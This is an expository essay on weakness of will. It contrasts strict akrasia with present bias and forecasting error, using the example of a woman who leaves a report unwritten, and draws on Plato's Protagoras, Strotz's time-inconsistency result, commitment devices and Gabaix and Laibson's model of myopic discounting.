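# Acting against one's better judgement: is weakness of will a failure to forecast outcomes?

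## What the dispute is about

Akrasia is freely and intentionally doing one thing while judging that another available action is better. The Greek word means lack of mastery; older translators wrote "incontinence", and most philosophers now say weakness of will. Examples include having one more drink than one thinks wise, putting off work for another evening, and taking out a second loan to pay off the first. People disagree about what goes wrong in such cases. One tradition, running from Plato's Socrates to some current economists, holds that people who act this way have misjudged the results of their options. Many other economists think they forecast well enough but give extra weight to the present. Most philosophers now accept that someone can take an option while still judging it worse.

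A person's "better judgement" is their own verdict on which option is better overall, and that verdict may be mistaken (Stroud and Svirsky, *Weakness of Will*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008). Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to hand his friend Jim, a runaway slave, over to the authorities. When he fails to do so, he acts against his better judgement, yet he acts well. Because the verdict is an overall one, someone who picks chocolate mousse over dry cereal, knowing that the cereal is healthier, shows no weakness of will if he thinks the mousse is the better dessert, everything considered.

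Donald Davidson, whose 1970 paper framed the later philosophical debate, counted an action as akratic when the agent does it intentionally, believes an alternative is open to her, and judges that alternative better, all things considered. Christine Tappolet notes in her encyclopedia entry *Weakness of Will* that many writers add two conditions. The action must be free, which separates akrasia from compulsion, and the person must hold the judgement at the moment she acts. Someone who thought on Monday that she should work on Tuesday, but no longer thinks so on Tuesday, has changed her mind and is not acting akratically if she doesn't work.

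### One unwritten report

Suppose a woman has a report to write. Writing it tonight would take 6 units of effort and bring 8 units of benefit tomorrow, measured on the same scale, so she would be 2 units better off. She watches television instead. Why does she do this?

She may underestimate the benefit. If she expects the report to bring only 5 units, writing it looks like a loss of 1, and leaving it alone is a sensible response to a false belief. Her mistake is in an outcome forecast, a belief about the burdens and benefits of an action. An observer who knows the benefit is 8 sees her choose the worse option, but she believes it is the better one, so nothing she does tonight goes against her own judgement.

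Or she may forecast the 8 correctly and weigh tomorrow at 0.7 of today. The benefit then counts for 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, less than the 6 of effort required now. Economists call this extra weight on the present, compared with any later time, present bias. It characteristically produces a reversal. On Monday the same woman wanted the report written, because the effort and the benefit both lay in the future. Both were multiplied by 0.7, which left 5.6 − 4.2 = 1.4 in favour of writing. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, a survey of how economists model decisions spread over time, work through the same structure with exercise and napping. The pattern appears whenever the benefit exceeds the effort but the discounted benefit does not; here 8 > 6 > 5.6.

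The remaining possibility is that she forecasts 8, gives tomorrow its full weight, concludes that writing is better by 2 units, and still does not write. This is akrasia in the strict sense, and the arithmetic does not explain it. Philosophers disagree about what happens to her conclusion at that moment. Thero (2024) distinguishes two kinds of akrasia by whether the agent can still access her normal belief about what is best as she acts.

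Present bias and strict akrasia are easy to confuse, and the difference depends on what the 0.7 describes. In present bias, it is part of her judgement, so on Tuesday evening she thinks television is the better choice and disagrees only with what she thought on Monday. In strict akrasia, her judgement remains 8 against 6, and the 0.7 describes how far her motivation has departed from it, so she acts against a judgement she still holds. She watches television in both cases, so her conduct alone cannot show which one it is.

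The two faults can also combine. A woman who expects 7 units and gives tomorrow's units a weight of 0.8 arrives at the same 5.6. Neither fault alone would have stopped her, because 7 and 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 are both more than 6.

### Forecasting the report and forecasting oneself

On Monday she can ask what will result from writing the report and whether she will write it. Her answer to the second question is a self-forecast, a belief about one's own later choices. A person can be right about one question and wrong about the other.

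The present-biased woman knows that the benefit is 8. If she is naive, meaning unaware of her future present bias, she expects to weigh 8 against 6 on Tuesday, as a patient person would, and promises her manager the report. If she is sophisticated, meaning fully aware of that bias, she foresees weighing 5.6 against 6 and knows she would not keep the promise. Many people presumably fall in between, and Ericson and Laibson describe such a person as expecting her future weight to be closer to 1 than it will be. Partial naivety can be enough to mislead her, since any expected weight above 0.75 leads her to predict that she will write the report (0.75 × 8 = 6).

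The reverse is just as possible. A woman may foresee that she will leave the report unwritten while wrongly expecting 5 units of benefit from it.

We can't tell from a missed deadline which kind of forecast failed. The person may have overrated their future patience, or they may have thought a four-hour job would take an hour, which is an ordinary error about the task. Ericson and Laibson leave open how much of people's underestimation of their own procrastination comes from naivety, how much from overconfidence about the effort required, and how much from poor memory.

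### Discounting without broken plans

A weight such as 0.7 belongs to a discount function, a rule giving the weight a benefit or cost receives according to how far off it is. The standard version in economics comes from Paul Samuelson's discounted-utility model of 1937. In the notation of Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, a benefit k periods away receives the weight

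D(k) = (1 / (1 + ρ))^k

where ρ is the discount rate. Each further period of delay multiplies the weight by the same fraction, which is why economists call this exponential or constant-rate discounting. Write δ for that fraction.

Constant-rate discounting can be extremely impatient, yet it produces no preference reversal, that is, no case of preferring the larger later option in advance and the smaller sooner one when it is at hand. The report shows why. Viewed n days before the evening in question, the effort has the weight δ^n and the benefit, a day later, δ^(n+1). The plan to write is therefore worth

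8 × δ^(n+1) − 6 × δ^n = δ^n × (8δ − 6).

The distance n affects only the factor in front, which is always positive. Whether the plan is worthwhile therefore depends on 8δ − 6, which does not change as the evening approaches. With δ at 0.9, she plans to write the report and writes it. With δ at 0.7, she never plans to write it, on Monday or a month earlier, so she breaks no resolution. Her preferences conflict when she gives Tuesday and Wednesday equal weight on Monday, but on Tuesday gives Wednesday only 0.7 of Tuesday's weight. Giving tomorrow a weight of 0.7 does not cause this conflict by itself.

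The economist Strotz proved the general result in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He imagined a person who chooses the best plan of spending over time, can reconsider it later, and turns out to be right about all her future desires and means. He showed that she will keep to the plan only if her discount function falls at a constant rate, which he called the harmony case. Under any other function that depends on distance from the present, she departs from her plan although she has learned nothing new, which economists call time inconsistency. Weights tied to a calendar date don't cause this conflict. Strotz's example was champagne on 26 September. If he values it more because that date is his birthday, the extra weight stays the same as the day approaches, and he has no reason to change his plan. Frederick and colleagues add that the person must use the same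 function every day, because someone who discounts at one constant rate on Monday and another on Tuesday can still depart from her plans.

Their standard illustration of a reversal is a person who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but $100 now to $110 tomorrow. No constant discount rate fits both choices. The evidence for such examples needs care, because in the studies they cite, the experimenters asked people both questions at about the same time and did not wait thirty days to see whether anyone switched. Money is also an imperfect stand-in for effort and enjoyment, the things the weights apply to. A person who can borrow and save freely has reason to consider interest rates when choosing between dated payments, however impatient she is for pleasure.

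Even a genuine preference reversal does not by itself prove present bias. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), a paper on estimating people's time preferences from their choices, treats reversal as the defining feature of present bias, but other models generate reversals too. In one, from *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026), a person's discounting varies at random, with a probability attached to each possible discount function. Discounting in the broad sense can also reflect an ordinary forecast. If the woman thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that her manager will cancel the project overnight, the 8 units are worth 5.6 to her in expectation, even if she is not at all impatient. For this reason Frederick and colleagues reserve "time preference" for a preference for immediate over delayed utility, and use "time discounting" for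 any reason to care less about a later consequence, including uncertainty.

### Commitment, and why the diagnosis matters

Commitment is restricting or penalising one's own later options in advance. Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009), in *Commitment Devices*, define a commitment device as an arrangement a person makes to help her fulfil her own future plans. Ericson and Laibson give the example of a smoker who flushes her cigarettes down the toilet. They exclude the general who burns a bridge behind her own army, because her purpose is to impress the enemy. Strotz distinguished binding oneself irrevocably from arranging a penalty for one's future self. He found examples of commitment in Christmas savings clubs and in his own decision to take a nine-month salary in twelve instalments, although this meant forgoing interest he could have used. He also wrote that people who cannot bind themselves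 can give up the ideal plan and choose the best one they will really follow.

A small penalty is enough to make the present-biased woman write the report. On Monday she gives a friend some money, which the friend keeps if she hasn't written it by Tuesday night. On Tuesday evening she values writing only 0.4 less than not writing, so she will write if failing to do so brings an immediate loss that hurts more than 0.4. If she would feel the loss only on Wednesday, it must be at least a little under 0.6, because she will discount it like anything else in the future. Since she expects on Monday to write the report and get her money back, she expects to lose nothing by the arrangement, and it secures a plan she values at 1.4.

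The woman who expects 5 units has no reason to pay for a device that would force her to write the report, because on Monday, too, she thinks it a waste of effort. Once she believes the correct figure, 8, she writes. The present-biased woman already believes it, so hearing it again changes nothing. Ericson and Laibson make the same contrast when they compare a distorted view of the future to an optical illusion. People who learn that they are subject to an illusion try to correct for it rather than restrict their future choices. A wish to be bound is therefore some evidence against a pure forecasting error. The absence of that wish is much weaker evidence for one, because a present-biased person who doesn't foresee her bias sees no need for binding, and even one who does may want to stay free in case a child falls ill on Tuesday.

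The remedy for strict akrasia is unclear. More information would not help a woman whose forecast and verdict are both right. A penalty might get her to write the report by giving her a new motive, but it would not change whatever kept her judgement from moving her. Philosophers base their proposals on their theories of what failed. Gary Watson, in a 1977 paper that *Weakness of Will* summarises, argued that the weak person has neglected to develop normal powers of self-control, which suggests training. Michael Smith holds that she has the capacity to bring her desires into line but does not exercise it. Tappolet observes that this does not explain why she fails to exercise it, and until someone explains that, it is hard to say what would help.

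Governments face a similar choice when they regulate loans. If people who borrow repeatedly have underestimated the cost, stating it clearly on the contract should help a good deal. If they know the cost but discount it, the statement will help little, and the case for limiting repeat loans is stronger.

### How the question moved between disciplines

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argued that no one who knows or believes another course to be better will continue on the present one. He attributed apparent weakness to bad measurement of pleasures and pains. Aristotle thought weakness of will was real and treated it as a matter of character. According to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Weakness of the Will*, the akratic person in his *Nicomachean Ethics* gives in to temptations that most people master. For centuries afterwards, the subject was part of moral philosophy, with blame as a central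 concern. In the twentieth century, R. M. Hare, in 1952, and then Davidson used it to test theories of action, asking how people could act against their judgement of what is best if intentional action follows from that judgement.

Economists came to the question by asking why people save. Frederick and colleagues trace the subject to John Rae, who in 1834 wrote of the passion that an immediately available pleasure awakens. Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, in 1889, blamed an incomplete picture of our future wants, and Arthur Pigou, in 1920, a defective "telescopic faculty". Economists therefore already had rival explanations for why someone might leave a report unwritten when Samuelson's model combined all these motives into a single discount rate. Strotz returned to the question in 1955, with an epigraph from the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus orders his crew to tie him up. Shefrin and Thaler (1978),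 in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, still complained that economists had discussed inconsistency and precommitment without dealing directly with self-control.

Meanwhile, the psychologist Richard Herrnstein reported in 1961 that animals divide their choices between two streams of reward in proportion to how large, frequent and immediate the rewards are. The psychiatrist George Ainslie inferred that in a single choice, they would choose the smaller reward only when it was close. In *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control*, Ainslie (2012) recalls his 1974 finding that animals will peck a key whose only effect is to prevent a later choice between a little food now and more food after a delay. In the 1990s David Laibson gave economists a simpler formula for the same pattern, with a single extra weight on the present.

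The meaning of akrasia has shifted. The magazine article *My Own Worst Enemy* (Aschwanden, 2015) defines it as acting against one's better judgement, then attributes it to time inconsistency, as though the two were one condition. Shefrin (2025) writes that economists typically speak of changing utility functions when people appear to change their minds over time. The philosophers' definition of akrasia excludes such changes of mind.

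## Socrates: people who choose worse have measured badly

The tradition that blames weakness of will on misjudged results begins with an argument near the end of Plato's *Protagoras* (1924, in W. R. M. Lamb's translation). Protagoras is a sophist, a teacher paid to prepare young men for private and public life. He and Socrates disagree about whether courage is a kind of knowledge, and Socrates asks what he thinks of knowledge itself. Most people, Socrates says, believe that anger, pleasure, pain, love or fear can overpower a person's knowledge and drag it about like a slave. Protagoras replies that it would be a disgrace for him, of all people, to think so little of knowledge.

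Ordinary people do not share this confidence, so Socrates imagines making his case to them. "The many", as translators call them, hold that people often know what is best and are able to do it, but do something else because they are "overcome by pleasure". Socrates attacks this explanation of akrasia.

### What "overcome by pleasure" comes to

Socrates first asks the many why they call some pleasures bad. Food, drink and sex are pleasant at the time, so they must be bad because of what follows, such as disease and poverty. The many agree that these consequences are bad because they bring pain and take away other pleasures. Socrates then asks about painful things that people call good, such as athletic training, military service and surgery. These lead to health, safety and wealth, which the many value for the pleasure they bring or the pain they remove. He asks them to name any other end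 they have in mind when they call something good or bad, and they cannot. By their own account, then, "good" and "pleasant" are two names for one thing, and so are "bad" and "painful".

Socrates argues that if "pleasure" and "good" name the same thing, either word can replace the other. Most people say that a man does what is bad, knowing it to be bad, because he is overcome by pleasure. Replacing "pleasure" with "good" gives the claim that he does it because he is overcome by the good. Socrates imagines a rude questioner laughing at this and asking whether the good was worth the bad. It can't have been, or the man would have made no mistake. Goods can fail to be worth the bad that comes with them only by being smaller or fewer, so "being overcome" means accepting more bad in exchange for less good. Socrates then replaces "good" and "bad" with "pleasure" and "pain", and the man now accepts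 more pain in exchange for less pleasure.

Scholars disagree about what makes the many's account absurd. Wolfsdorf (2006), in *The Ridiculousness of Being Overcome by Pleasure*, finds a contradiction in it. If goods overcome a man, his act must contain more good than bad, but if the act is a mistake, it must contain more bad than good. Gerasimos Santas held instead that the account conflicts with a psychological law that people always seek the most pleasure. Gregory Vlastos held that it conflicts with the principle that nobody knowingly takes the smaller of two goods.

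The contradiction appears only if "overcome" means "outweighed". The many could answer that they meant the man's desire for the drink was strong, however little the drink was worth. A strong desire for a small good is not contradictory. To show that this never happens, Socrates needs a claim about what moves people to act. Wolfsdorf agrees that Socrates introduces one only later, as a separate reason for rejecting the popular view.

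### Sizes, sounds and the art of measurement

The many might also object that a pleasure now is quite different from a pleasure or pain later. Socrates replies that the two can differ only in the amount of pleasure or pain. Nearness doesn't change what a pleasure is worth, so someone skilled at weighing puts both near and remote pleasures and pains on the scales and takes whichever side is heavier.

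A pleasure seems larger when it is near, just as things of the same size look larger close up and sounds of equal strength seem louder. Socrates asks his audience to suppose that living well depended on choosing large things and avoiding small ones. People who relied on "the power of appearance" would keep changing their minds and regretting their choices. An art of measurement would show them the true sizes, so appearances would no longer mislead them. Since the many think living well depends on choosing greater pleasures and lesser pains, they need a similar art for measuring pleasures and pains. Socrates concludes that a person who chooses worse lacks this art, and that being overcome by pleasure is "ignorance in the highest degree". Plato has him add, surely with some irony, that the sophists profess to cure this ignorance and that the many fare badly because they won't pay the fees.

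In the example of the unwritten report, suppose that anything a day or more away looks 0.7 of its true size. On Monday the effort of 6 looks like 4.2 and the benefit of 8 looks like 5.6, so the woman correctly concludes that she should write the report. On Tuesday evening the effort is immediate and looks like 6, while the benefit still looks like 5.6, so she decides that television is better. On Wednesday the benefit she missed is immediate and looks like 8, while the effort she avoided looks like 4.2, and she regrets not writing.

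The woman Socrates describes has the same numbers as the present-biased woman, but her 0.7 is a mistake rather than a weight. On Tuesday she believes the benefit will be only 5.6, and she acts consistently on that wrong forecast. What the many call akrasia is therefore a judgement shift, a change of verdict at the moment of temptation. Obdrzalek (2023), in *Evaluative Illusion in Plato's Protagoras*, points out that this instability distinguishes her from an intemperate person, who always overrates sweets compared with health.

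Socrates puts off saying what the art of measurement consists of, and his comparison with sight doesn't settle it. Someone who thinks a distant horse is smaller than a near one can hold a measuring stick against each, but nobody can do that with two pleasures that have not happened yet. Obdrzalek suggests that the equivalent is to put oneself in the same mental relation to both. The woman did so on Monday, when effort and benefit both lay ahead and looked smaller in the same proportion. Storey (2018), in *Sex, Wealth, & Courage*, thinks the art is a reliable way of telling real value from apparent value, not anything like a tape measure, and that it requires understanding why things such as health are good.

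### Which premises carry the weight

The conclusion could hold without hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only good. In *Where Socratic Akrasia Meets the Platonic Good*, Pasnau (2021) argues that the argument would work with any single value, provided that all goods were amounts of it. This helps Plato, because his Socrates rejects hedonism in other dialogues. Many scholars think Socrates only borrows the view from ordinary people here, to show what follows from their own opinions.

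The single scale matters much more. Pasnau distinguishes it from mere comparability. Everything a shopper buys has a price, so all her purchases are comparable, but she may still find shoes irresistible while knowing that other things are worth more to her. For Socrates' argument to work, shoes and groceries must differ only in the amount of good they contain. Some choices are like that, as when a nurse offers a blood donor two needles that work equally well, one almost painless and the other quite painful. We can't make sense of a donor who picks the painful one without some bizarre further story.

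The example is convincing partly because both needles go in at the same moment. Suppose instead that the choice is between a small jab today and a much worse one next month. The pains are of the same kind and the later one is clearly greater, yet it is easy to understand why someone would put off the small jab, as people put off going to the dentist. Socrates has said that delay doesn't change how much a pain counts, but he has not yet shown that it can't change how strongly a person wants to avoid it.

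Socrates therefore needs a further premise, that people act on what they believe is best. He states it after he has explained the lapse as ignorance. He says that no one who knows or thinks a better action is open to him will carry on with the worse one, and that it is not in human nature to go willingly after what one thinks evil. The sophists agree at once, and he gives no independent argument for the premise. Some readers have looked for it earlier, where Socrates says that one "must" take the course in which pleasure outweighs pain. The Greek could mean either that people ought to take that course or that they cannot help taking it. Wolfsdorf reads the sentence as advice, because at that point Socrates has given his listeners no reason to take it as a psychological law.

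The premise has a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker form, action follows belief. A person may strongly desire an option she thinks worse, but she never acts on that desire while she thinks so. The denial of akrasia needs only this form. In the stronger form, desire itself follows belief. Storey attributes the stronger form to Socrates, who defines fear as an expectation of evil and so appears to treat the emotion as a kind of belief.

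### Why should nearness distort?

Terry Penner, Terence Irwin and others have defended the traditional reading, on which the mistake is purely one of calculation. A near pleasure looks larger than it is, the person accepts the appearance, and she acts on the resulting belief. Several scholars reply that this doesn't explain why nearness makes a pleasure look larger. Daniel Devereux observed that people can overestimate the size of a near object because it fills more of the visual field, but that nothing comparable seems to happen with pleasures unless desire is involved. He concluded that Socrates must recognise non-rational desires, which arise independently of any view about what is good and then distort the estimate of the pleasure.

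Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith make the same objection using the example of a chocolate tart. A man who has just finished an enormous meal turns it down for the sake of his health. A little later, when he is not quite so full, he eats it. If his only error is in measurement, they ask, why did his measurement change when he had learned nothing new? Rachel Singpurwalla answers that how good a pleasure appears reflects how strongly it attracts us, which often depends on how near it is. She treats the non-rational desire as a belief that rests on appearances and resists correction.

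Obdrzalek thinks these proposals double the puzzle, because we must now explain both why people desire near pleasures more and why wanting something sooner should make them expect to enjoy it more. Singpurwalla avoids the second question by treating the desire as a belief, but she then explains one belief by another, as the traditional reading does. The man with the tart has learned something new, that he is hungry enough to enjoy it. This answers the example but not the objection. If his appetite had stayed the same and the waiter had merely set the tart in front of him, we would still have to explain why his calculation changed.

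Obdrzalek argues that the misleading appearances must be pictures in the mind, because someone choosing between two pleasures is experiencing neither, whereas someone comparing a near tree with a distant one can see both. She suggests that people picture near pleasures in more detail, that a detailed picture gives more pleasure in advance, and that they use this foretaste to estimate the pleasure to come. In a later dialogue, the *Philebus*, Plato describes a man who enjoys picturing himself with heaps of gold. Obdrzalek grants that Plato never claims that near pleasures produce more vivid pictures, and offers the idea only as an explanation Socrates could give.

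She supports it with a 2008 study by Karim Kassam, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, who asked people how happy $20 would make them when they received it, whether today or on various later dates. People expected less happiness from the later payments, and 43 per cent of the decline appeared with a delay of one day. Since nobody had to choose between the payments, the answers seem to be forecasts rather than expressions of impatience. But they concern only happiness over money, and they don't show how much of people's impatience the forecasts explain. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that vividness could explain only part of the preference for the near.

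Walter Mischel's experiments on children who could have a larger treat if they waited are harder to interpret. In one, children gave in sooner when the experimenters told them to think about how crunchy and salty pretzels are than when they told them to think of pretzels as long and brown. A vivid picture weakens resistance, but it may do so either by raising the child's estimate of the pleasure, as Obdrzalek's account requires, or by making the child want the pretzel more without changing the estimate, as the many would say. In the better-known version, children who could have one marshmallow now or two after fifteen minutes hid their heads in their arms and pounded the floor with their feet. It is hard to believe that those who gave in had come to expect more pleasure from one marshmallow than from two. Obdrzalek admits the difficulty and suggests that fifteen minutes may seem an eternity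 to a small child.

Storey argues instead that the many do not measure at all. They have never asked why health or wealth is worth having, so they have no common scale for comparing the pleasure of a drink with the badness of disease. The drink's appeal is obvious from looking at it, while the value of health takes reasoning to see. Without a way to compare them, whatever catches their attention can decide their choice, much as a squeaky chair distracts a reader who thinks it unimportant. This reading suits the dialogue's examples, which set food, drink and sex against illness and poverty. Obdrzalek objects, with better support from the text, that the many have already agreed that health matters for the pleasure it brings by the time Socrates introduces the illusion, and that he describes the art of measurement as a study of excess and deficiency.

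### Is akrasia impossible, or only avoidable?

Socrates applies his conclusion to anyone who knows or merely believes that another action is better. Pasnau thinks the two arguments he finds in the passage support much less. The early exchange with Protagoras rests on an ideal of knowledge so demanding that nobody who acted against it would count as having it. That allows akrasia in everyone who falls short of the ideal, which may be everyone. The longer argument about pleasure excludes akrasia only in someone who sees every choice as a matter of more or less of the same thing, and most people don't. A person may accept hedonism in discussion and still be drawn to chocolate or wine out of proportion to the pleasure she expects from it. Pasnau therefore takes the remark that yielding to oneself is "nothing but ignorance" to explain why akrasia occurs, not to deny that it does.

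This gives Socrates a better argument but strains the sentence about belief. On Obdrzalek's literal reading of that sentence, people can act against what they thought earlier, but never against what they think at the time. Other scholars also narrow the conclusion. Clark (2012) argues that the passage establishes only the strength of knowledge and does not deny akrasia. Castro Lemus (2025), in *Protágoras*, maintains that Plato already leaves room for the irrational in human conduct.

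In the most recent defence of the measurement account, *The Power of Knowledge in Plato's Protagoras (352a8-358e6)*, Sermamoglou-Soulmaidi (2025) argues that critics find Socrates implausible because they have an ordinary idea of knowledge in mind. She says that if a person knows what is good for her, however near or far off it is, we can at least plausibly expect her to act on it, even against a strong contrary desire. This is reasonable, but it leaves open what happens to people whose grasp is weaker. In *Ignorance in Plato's Protagoras*, Liu (2022) argues that some of these people are not ignorant, because ignorance here means letting appearances govern one's judgement, and a person can lack knowledge but still distrust appearances. Because such a person is alert to the health risks of pastries, she can refuse them even when they look especially good.

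The claim about knowledge could easily become empty. If a woman weighed the pleasures correctly and drank anyway, Socrates could reply that she did not really have the art of measurement. To rule out that reply, we would need a way to recognise the art other than by good conduct, and Socrates puts off saying what the art is.

The broader claim about belief rests on the premise that the sophists accepted without argument. Aristotle thought it contradicted the plain facts, while Hare defended a similar denial by appealing to what it means to judge that one ought to do something. The comparison with sight gives the claim less support than Socrates needs. Someone who measures two lines that look unequal, and finds them equal, stops believing that they are unequal, although they still look it. The appearance has no further effect on her, because all she wants from the lines is their true length.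 But a drink that still looks delicious after she has measured its bad effects may still attract her. If she says as she lifts the glass that it isn't worth it, Socrates has to maintain that she has, at that moment, stopped believing so.

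## Modern accounts of weakness of will as bad forecasting

Socrates thought that pleasures look larger when they are near, but he did not explain why. Some economists have looked for the reason in how people imagine the future. Böhm-Bawerk thought we picture our future wants incompletely because we lack the imagination or won't make the effort, and because some wants never come to mind. Pigou thought our "telescopic faculty" was defective, and defended this by arguing that past pleasures look smaller to us just as future ones do. If last summer's holiday now seems less pleasant than it was, impatience can't be the reason, because nobody is impatient for something that is over. This supports Pigou's claim that distance in time distorts our view of pleasures, but it doesn't show how much of our preference for near pleasures comes from that distortion.

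In *Myopia and Discounting* (2017), Gabaix and Laibson build a mathematical model in which a perfectly patient person acts impatiently because she can't foresee the future clearly. They compare her to a driver who sees a pothole far ahead, thinks it is small, and discovers its size too late to avoid it. Hitting the pothole doesn't show that the driver cared less about the impact because it lay in the future. They present poor foresight as operating alongside present bias.

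### A patient person who can't see far

Suppose a woman must choose between two rewards that arrive at different dates. She would give a distant reward its full weight if she knew its value, but she can only estimate that value by imagining the reward. The value she imagines, s, is the true value u plus a random error. The errors average zero, so she is as likely to overestimate a reward as to underestimate it. Gabaix and Laibson's key assumption is that the errors grow with distance. In their leading case, the variance of the error, a measure of its typical size, is σε² × t for a reward t periods away, so she sees the value of an immediate reward exactly.

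She also has a belief about rewards of this kind before she imagines this one. In Gabaix and Laibson's example, visits to Philadelphia have some average value, but a visit in June may be much better than one in January. This belief is her prior, with mean µ and variance σu². Let the mean be zero for now.

If she imagines a distant trip as marvellous, part of the marvel is probably error, because marvellous trips are rarer than ordinary ones. She should therefore shade her estimate towards the average, and shade it more when her imagination is less reliable. When the errors and the prior both follow a normal distribution, the best method is to weight each source of information by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. The weight on what she imagines is then

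D(t) = (1 / (σε² t)) / (1 / (σε² t) + 1 / σu²) = 1 / (1 + αt)

where α = σε² / σu² is the ratio of the noise variance per period to the prior variance. Her estimate is D(t) × s. Since the errors cancel out over many people or occasions, a reward truly worth u receives an average estimate of D(t) × u.

This is the formula for hyperbolic discounting, in which weights fall steeply over short delays and slowly over long ones. With α at 0.1, the weight falls from 1 to 0.5 over the first ten periods and only to 0.33 over the next ten. Gabaix and Laibson call this as-if discounting, because the woman acts as if she cared less about later rewards, although she is only unsure of their size.

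As-if discounting produces preference reversals. Suppose α is still 0.1 and she chooses between a reward worth 10 and one worth 14 that comes five periods later. When the smaller reward is at hand, she correctly values it at 10 and estimates the larger one at 14 / 1.5 = 9.33 on average, so she takes the 10. Ten periods earlier, she would have estimated the smaller reward at 10 / 2 = 5 and the larger one at 14 / 2.5 = 5.6 on average, and she would have chosen to wait. The two average estimates are equal when the smaller reward is 2.5 periods away.

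Individual estimates vary widely around these averages. If the prior has a standard deviation of 10, Gabaix and Laibson's formula implies that about 53 per cent of people would choose the larger reward ten periods ahead, and about 56 per cent would choose the smaller one once it was available. Many people would never switch, and some would switch from the smaller reward to the larger. The formula gives only a majority for the smaller reward at that point, because people's estimates of the later reward still contain error, whereas Gabaix and Laibson write that everyone will take the smaller one.

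### What the model needs from the noise and the prior

The shape of the discounting depends on how the noise grows with distance into the future. Constant-rate discounting, which produces no reversals, requires the variance of the noise to rise exponentially, an assumption Gabaix and Laibson call heroic. If the noise is the same for every future date, the result is present bias, in which the present gets extra weight and all later dates are discounted by the same amount.

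The unwritten report fits this last case. Suppose the noise variance for any future event is 3/7 of the prior variance, which gives a weight of 1 / (1 + 3/7) = 0.7. The woman's average estimates on Monday and Tuesday then match the numbers of the present-biased woman and of the woman in Socrates' account. Like them, she plans to write but ends up watching television. Gabaix and Laibson imagine a "confused social scientist" who fits a discount function to such choices. He recovers D(t) exactly, although the people he observes do not discount the future.

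The impatience also depends on a prior mean near zero. If the mean is 1 and α is 0.1, an event worth −1 looks neutral on average when it is ten periods away, and attractive when it is further off. An event worth 0.5 looks better the more distant it is. Gabaix and Laibson give three reasons to expect a mean near zero. Good and bad events are both common. Even a pleasant event may have no net value once we subtract the value of what else we could have done with the time. And people may judge an option by how far it departs from what they expected of it, which makes the average departure zero. These reasons are plausible for a random future event but weaker for going to the gym or writing a report, which people usually think of as worthwhile before they consider any particular occasion.

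In another version of the model, the future value of an option is the sum of many effects, and the person brings only some of them to mind. If she thinks of seven effects out of ten, her estimate changes by only 70% as much as the true value does. This is close to Böhm-Bawerk's idea that some wants never occur to us. Gabaix and Laibson add that distant events may take more effort to imagine, so a sensible person would bring fewer of their effects to mind. The unwillingness to make the effort that Böhm-Bawerk described might therefore be reasonable.

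The woman underestimates the report, which is worth 8, but she can't do better with the information she has. If her prior is accurate, the things she values at 5.6 are worth 5.6 on average. Gabaix and Laibson conclude that reversals of this kind reflect the arrival of information, "not weakness of will". They agree with Socrates that she never acts against her current judgement, but they don't attribute her choice to ignorance that she could have avoided by measuring more carefully.

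### How to tell poor foresight from impatience

The woman in this model never wants to commit in advance, because she knows she will see both options more clearly later and committing now would force her to follow the less informed judgement. Gabaix and Laibson suggest that this may be why there are so few products whose only purpose is commitment. People's naivety about their own present bias would explain this scarcity equally well.

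They think present bias and poor foresight can be told apart by how people change as they learn. A present-biased person who comes to understand her own behaviour keeps the same time preferences but starts to want protection from them. Their example is a man of fifty who plays too much computer chess and finally realises that he has to delete the program. Someone with poor foresight learns from experience to forecast better, so her plans and choices come to match, and she still has no wish to restrict her future choices.

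The model also predicts that people will be more patient when they have more experience with the kind of choice they face, more time to think, or better information about the results. Bisin and Hyndman found that procrastination declines as people gain experience of a task. Imas, Kuhn and Mironova asked people to divide work between the present and a later date, and made some wait an hour before deciding. Those who waited chose more patiently. Among them, the people best at processing information were relatively more patient, which suggests that thinking played some part, though the hour may also have let temptation fade.

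Blanchard and Hayden gave monkeys an abstract choice on a computer screen between sooner and later rewards, and the monkeys acted as if they discounted later rewards at 10 per cent per second. The same monkeys showed very little discounting in an on-screen search for food with the same timing. Their apparent impatience seems to have come from not understanding the abstract task. This explanation is much less plausible for a dieter tempted by a biscuit, and the finding applies best to choices that are unfamiliar or hard to work out. Experiments that keep the complexity of a choice but remove the delay test the idea more directly.

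Some other evidence that Gabaix and Laibson cite could support either side. People with higher scores on intelligence tests discount less, and people who have to remember something while they choose discount more. Differences in forecasting ability would explain both findings, but so would differences in the ability to resist what is immediately attractive. The forecasting account better explains why discount rates measured in different areas of life, such as health and money, are only weakly related. If a single trait of impatience governed all such choices, the rates should agree more closely, whereas a person who forecasts well about money may not forecast equally well about health.

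### Optimism about one's own time

Forecasting errors run in both directions in Gabaix and Laibson's model, but people mostly underestimate how long their own work will take. This happens because they forecast from the details of the task at hand and neglect how similar tasks have usually gone, a tendency the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the "planning fallacy". Breig, Gibson and Shrader (2020), in *Why Do We Procrastinate?*, cite a survey by Roy and colleagues that found this optimism in predictions ranging from the time needed to fill out tax forms to the time spent queuing for petrol.

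A person can also judge a task correctly but misjudge what else will happen that day. Breig and colleagues model this mistake. A woman has ten tasks to divide between two days. Each day she may also face a demand on her time that she doesn't control, such as car trouble. Each day's burden is the square of the sum of her tasks and that demand, so one very full day is worse than two moderately full ones. If she plans in advance and expects the two days to be alike, she assigns five tasks to each.

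When the day comes, her car breaks down, and dealing with it takes as much effort as four tasks. She expects no such trouble tomorrow. If she sticks to her plan, the total burden of the two days is (5 + 4)² + 5² = 106. If she does three tasks today and seven tomorrow, it is 7² + 7² = 98. She therefore puts off two tasks, although she gives tomorrow the same weight as today. An observer who did not know about the car might call her present-biased, because someone with no car trouble would also do three tasks today if she gave tomorrow's burden only 3/7 (about 0.43) as much weight as today's.

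One unexpected breakdown doesn't show that she planned badly. If her beliefs were accurate, days would be easier than expected about as often as harder, and she would do more than she planned about as often as less. She will steadily put work off only if she keeps expecting fewer demands than arrive and also thinks that today is exceptional. In the model, if she expected another demand of four tomorrow, she would have no reason to move any work and would do her five tasks today.

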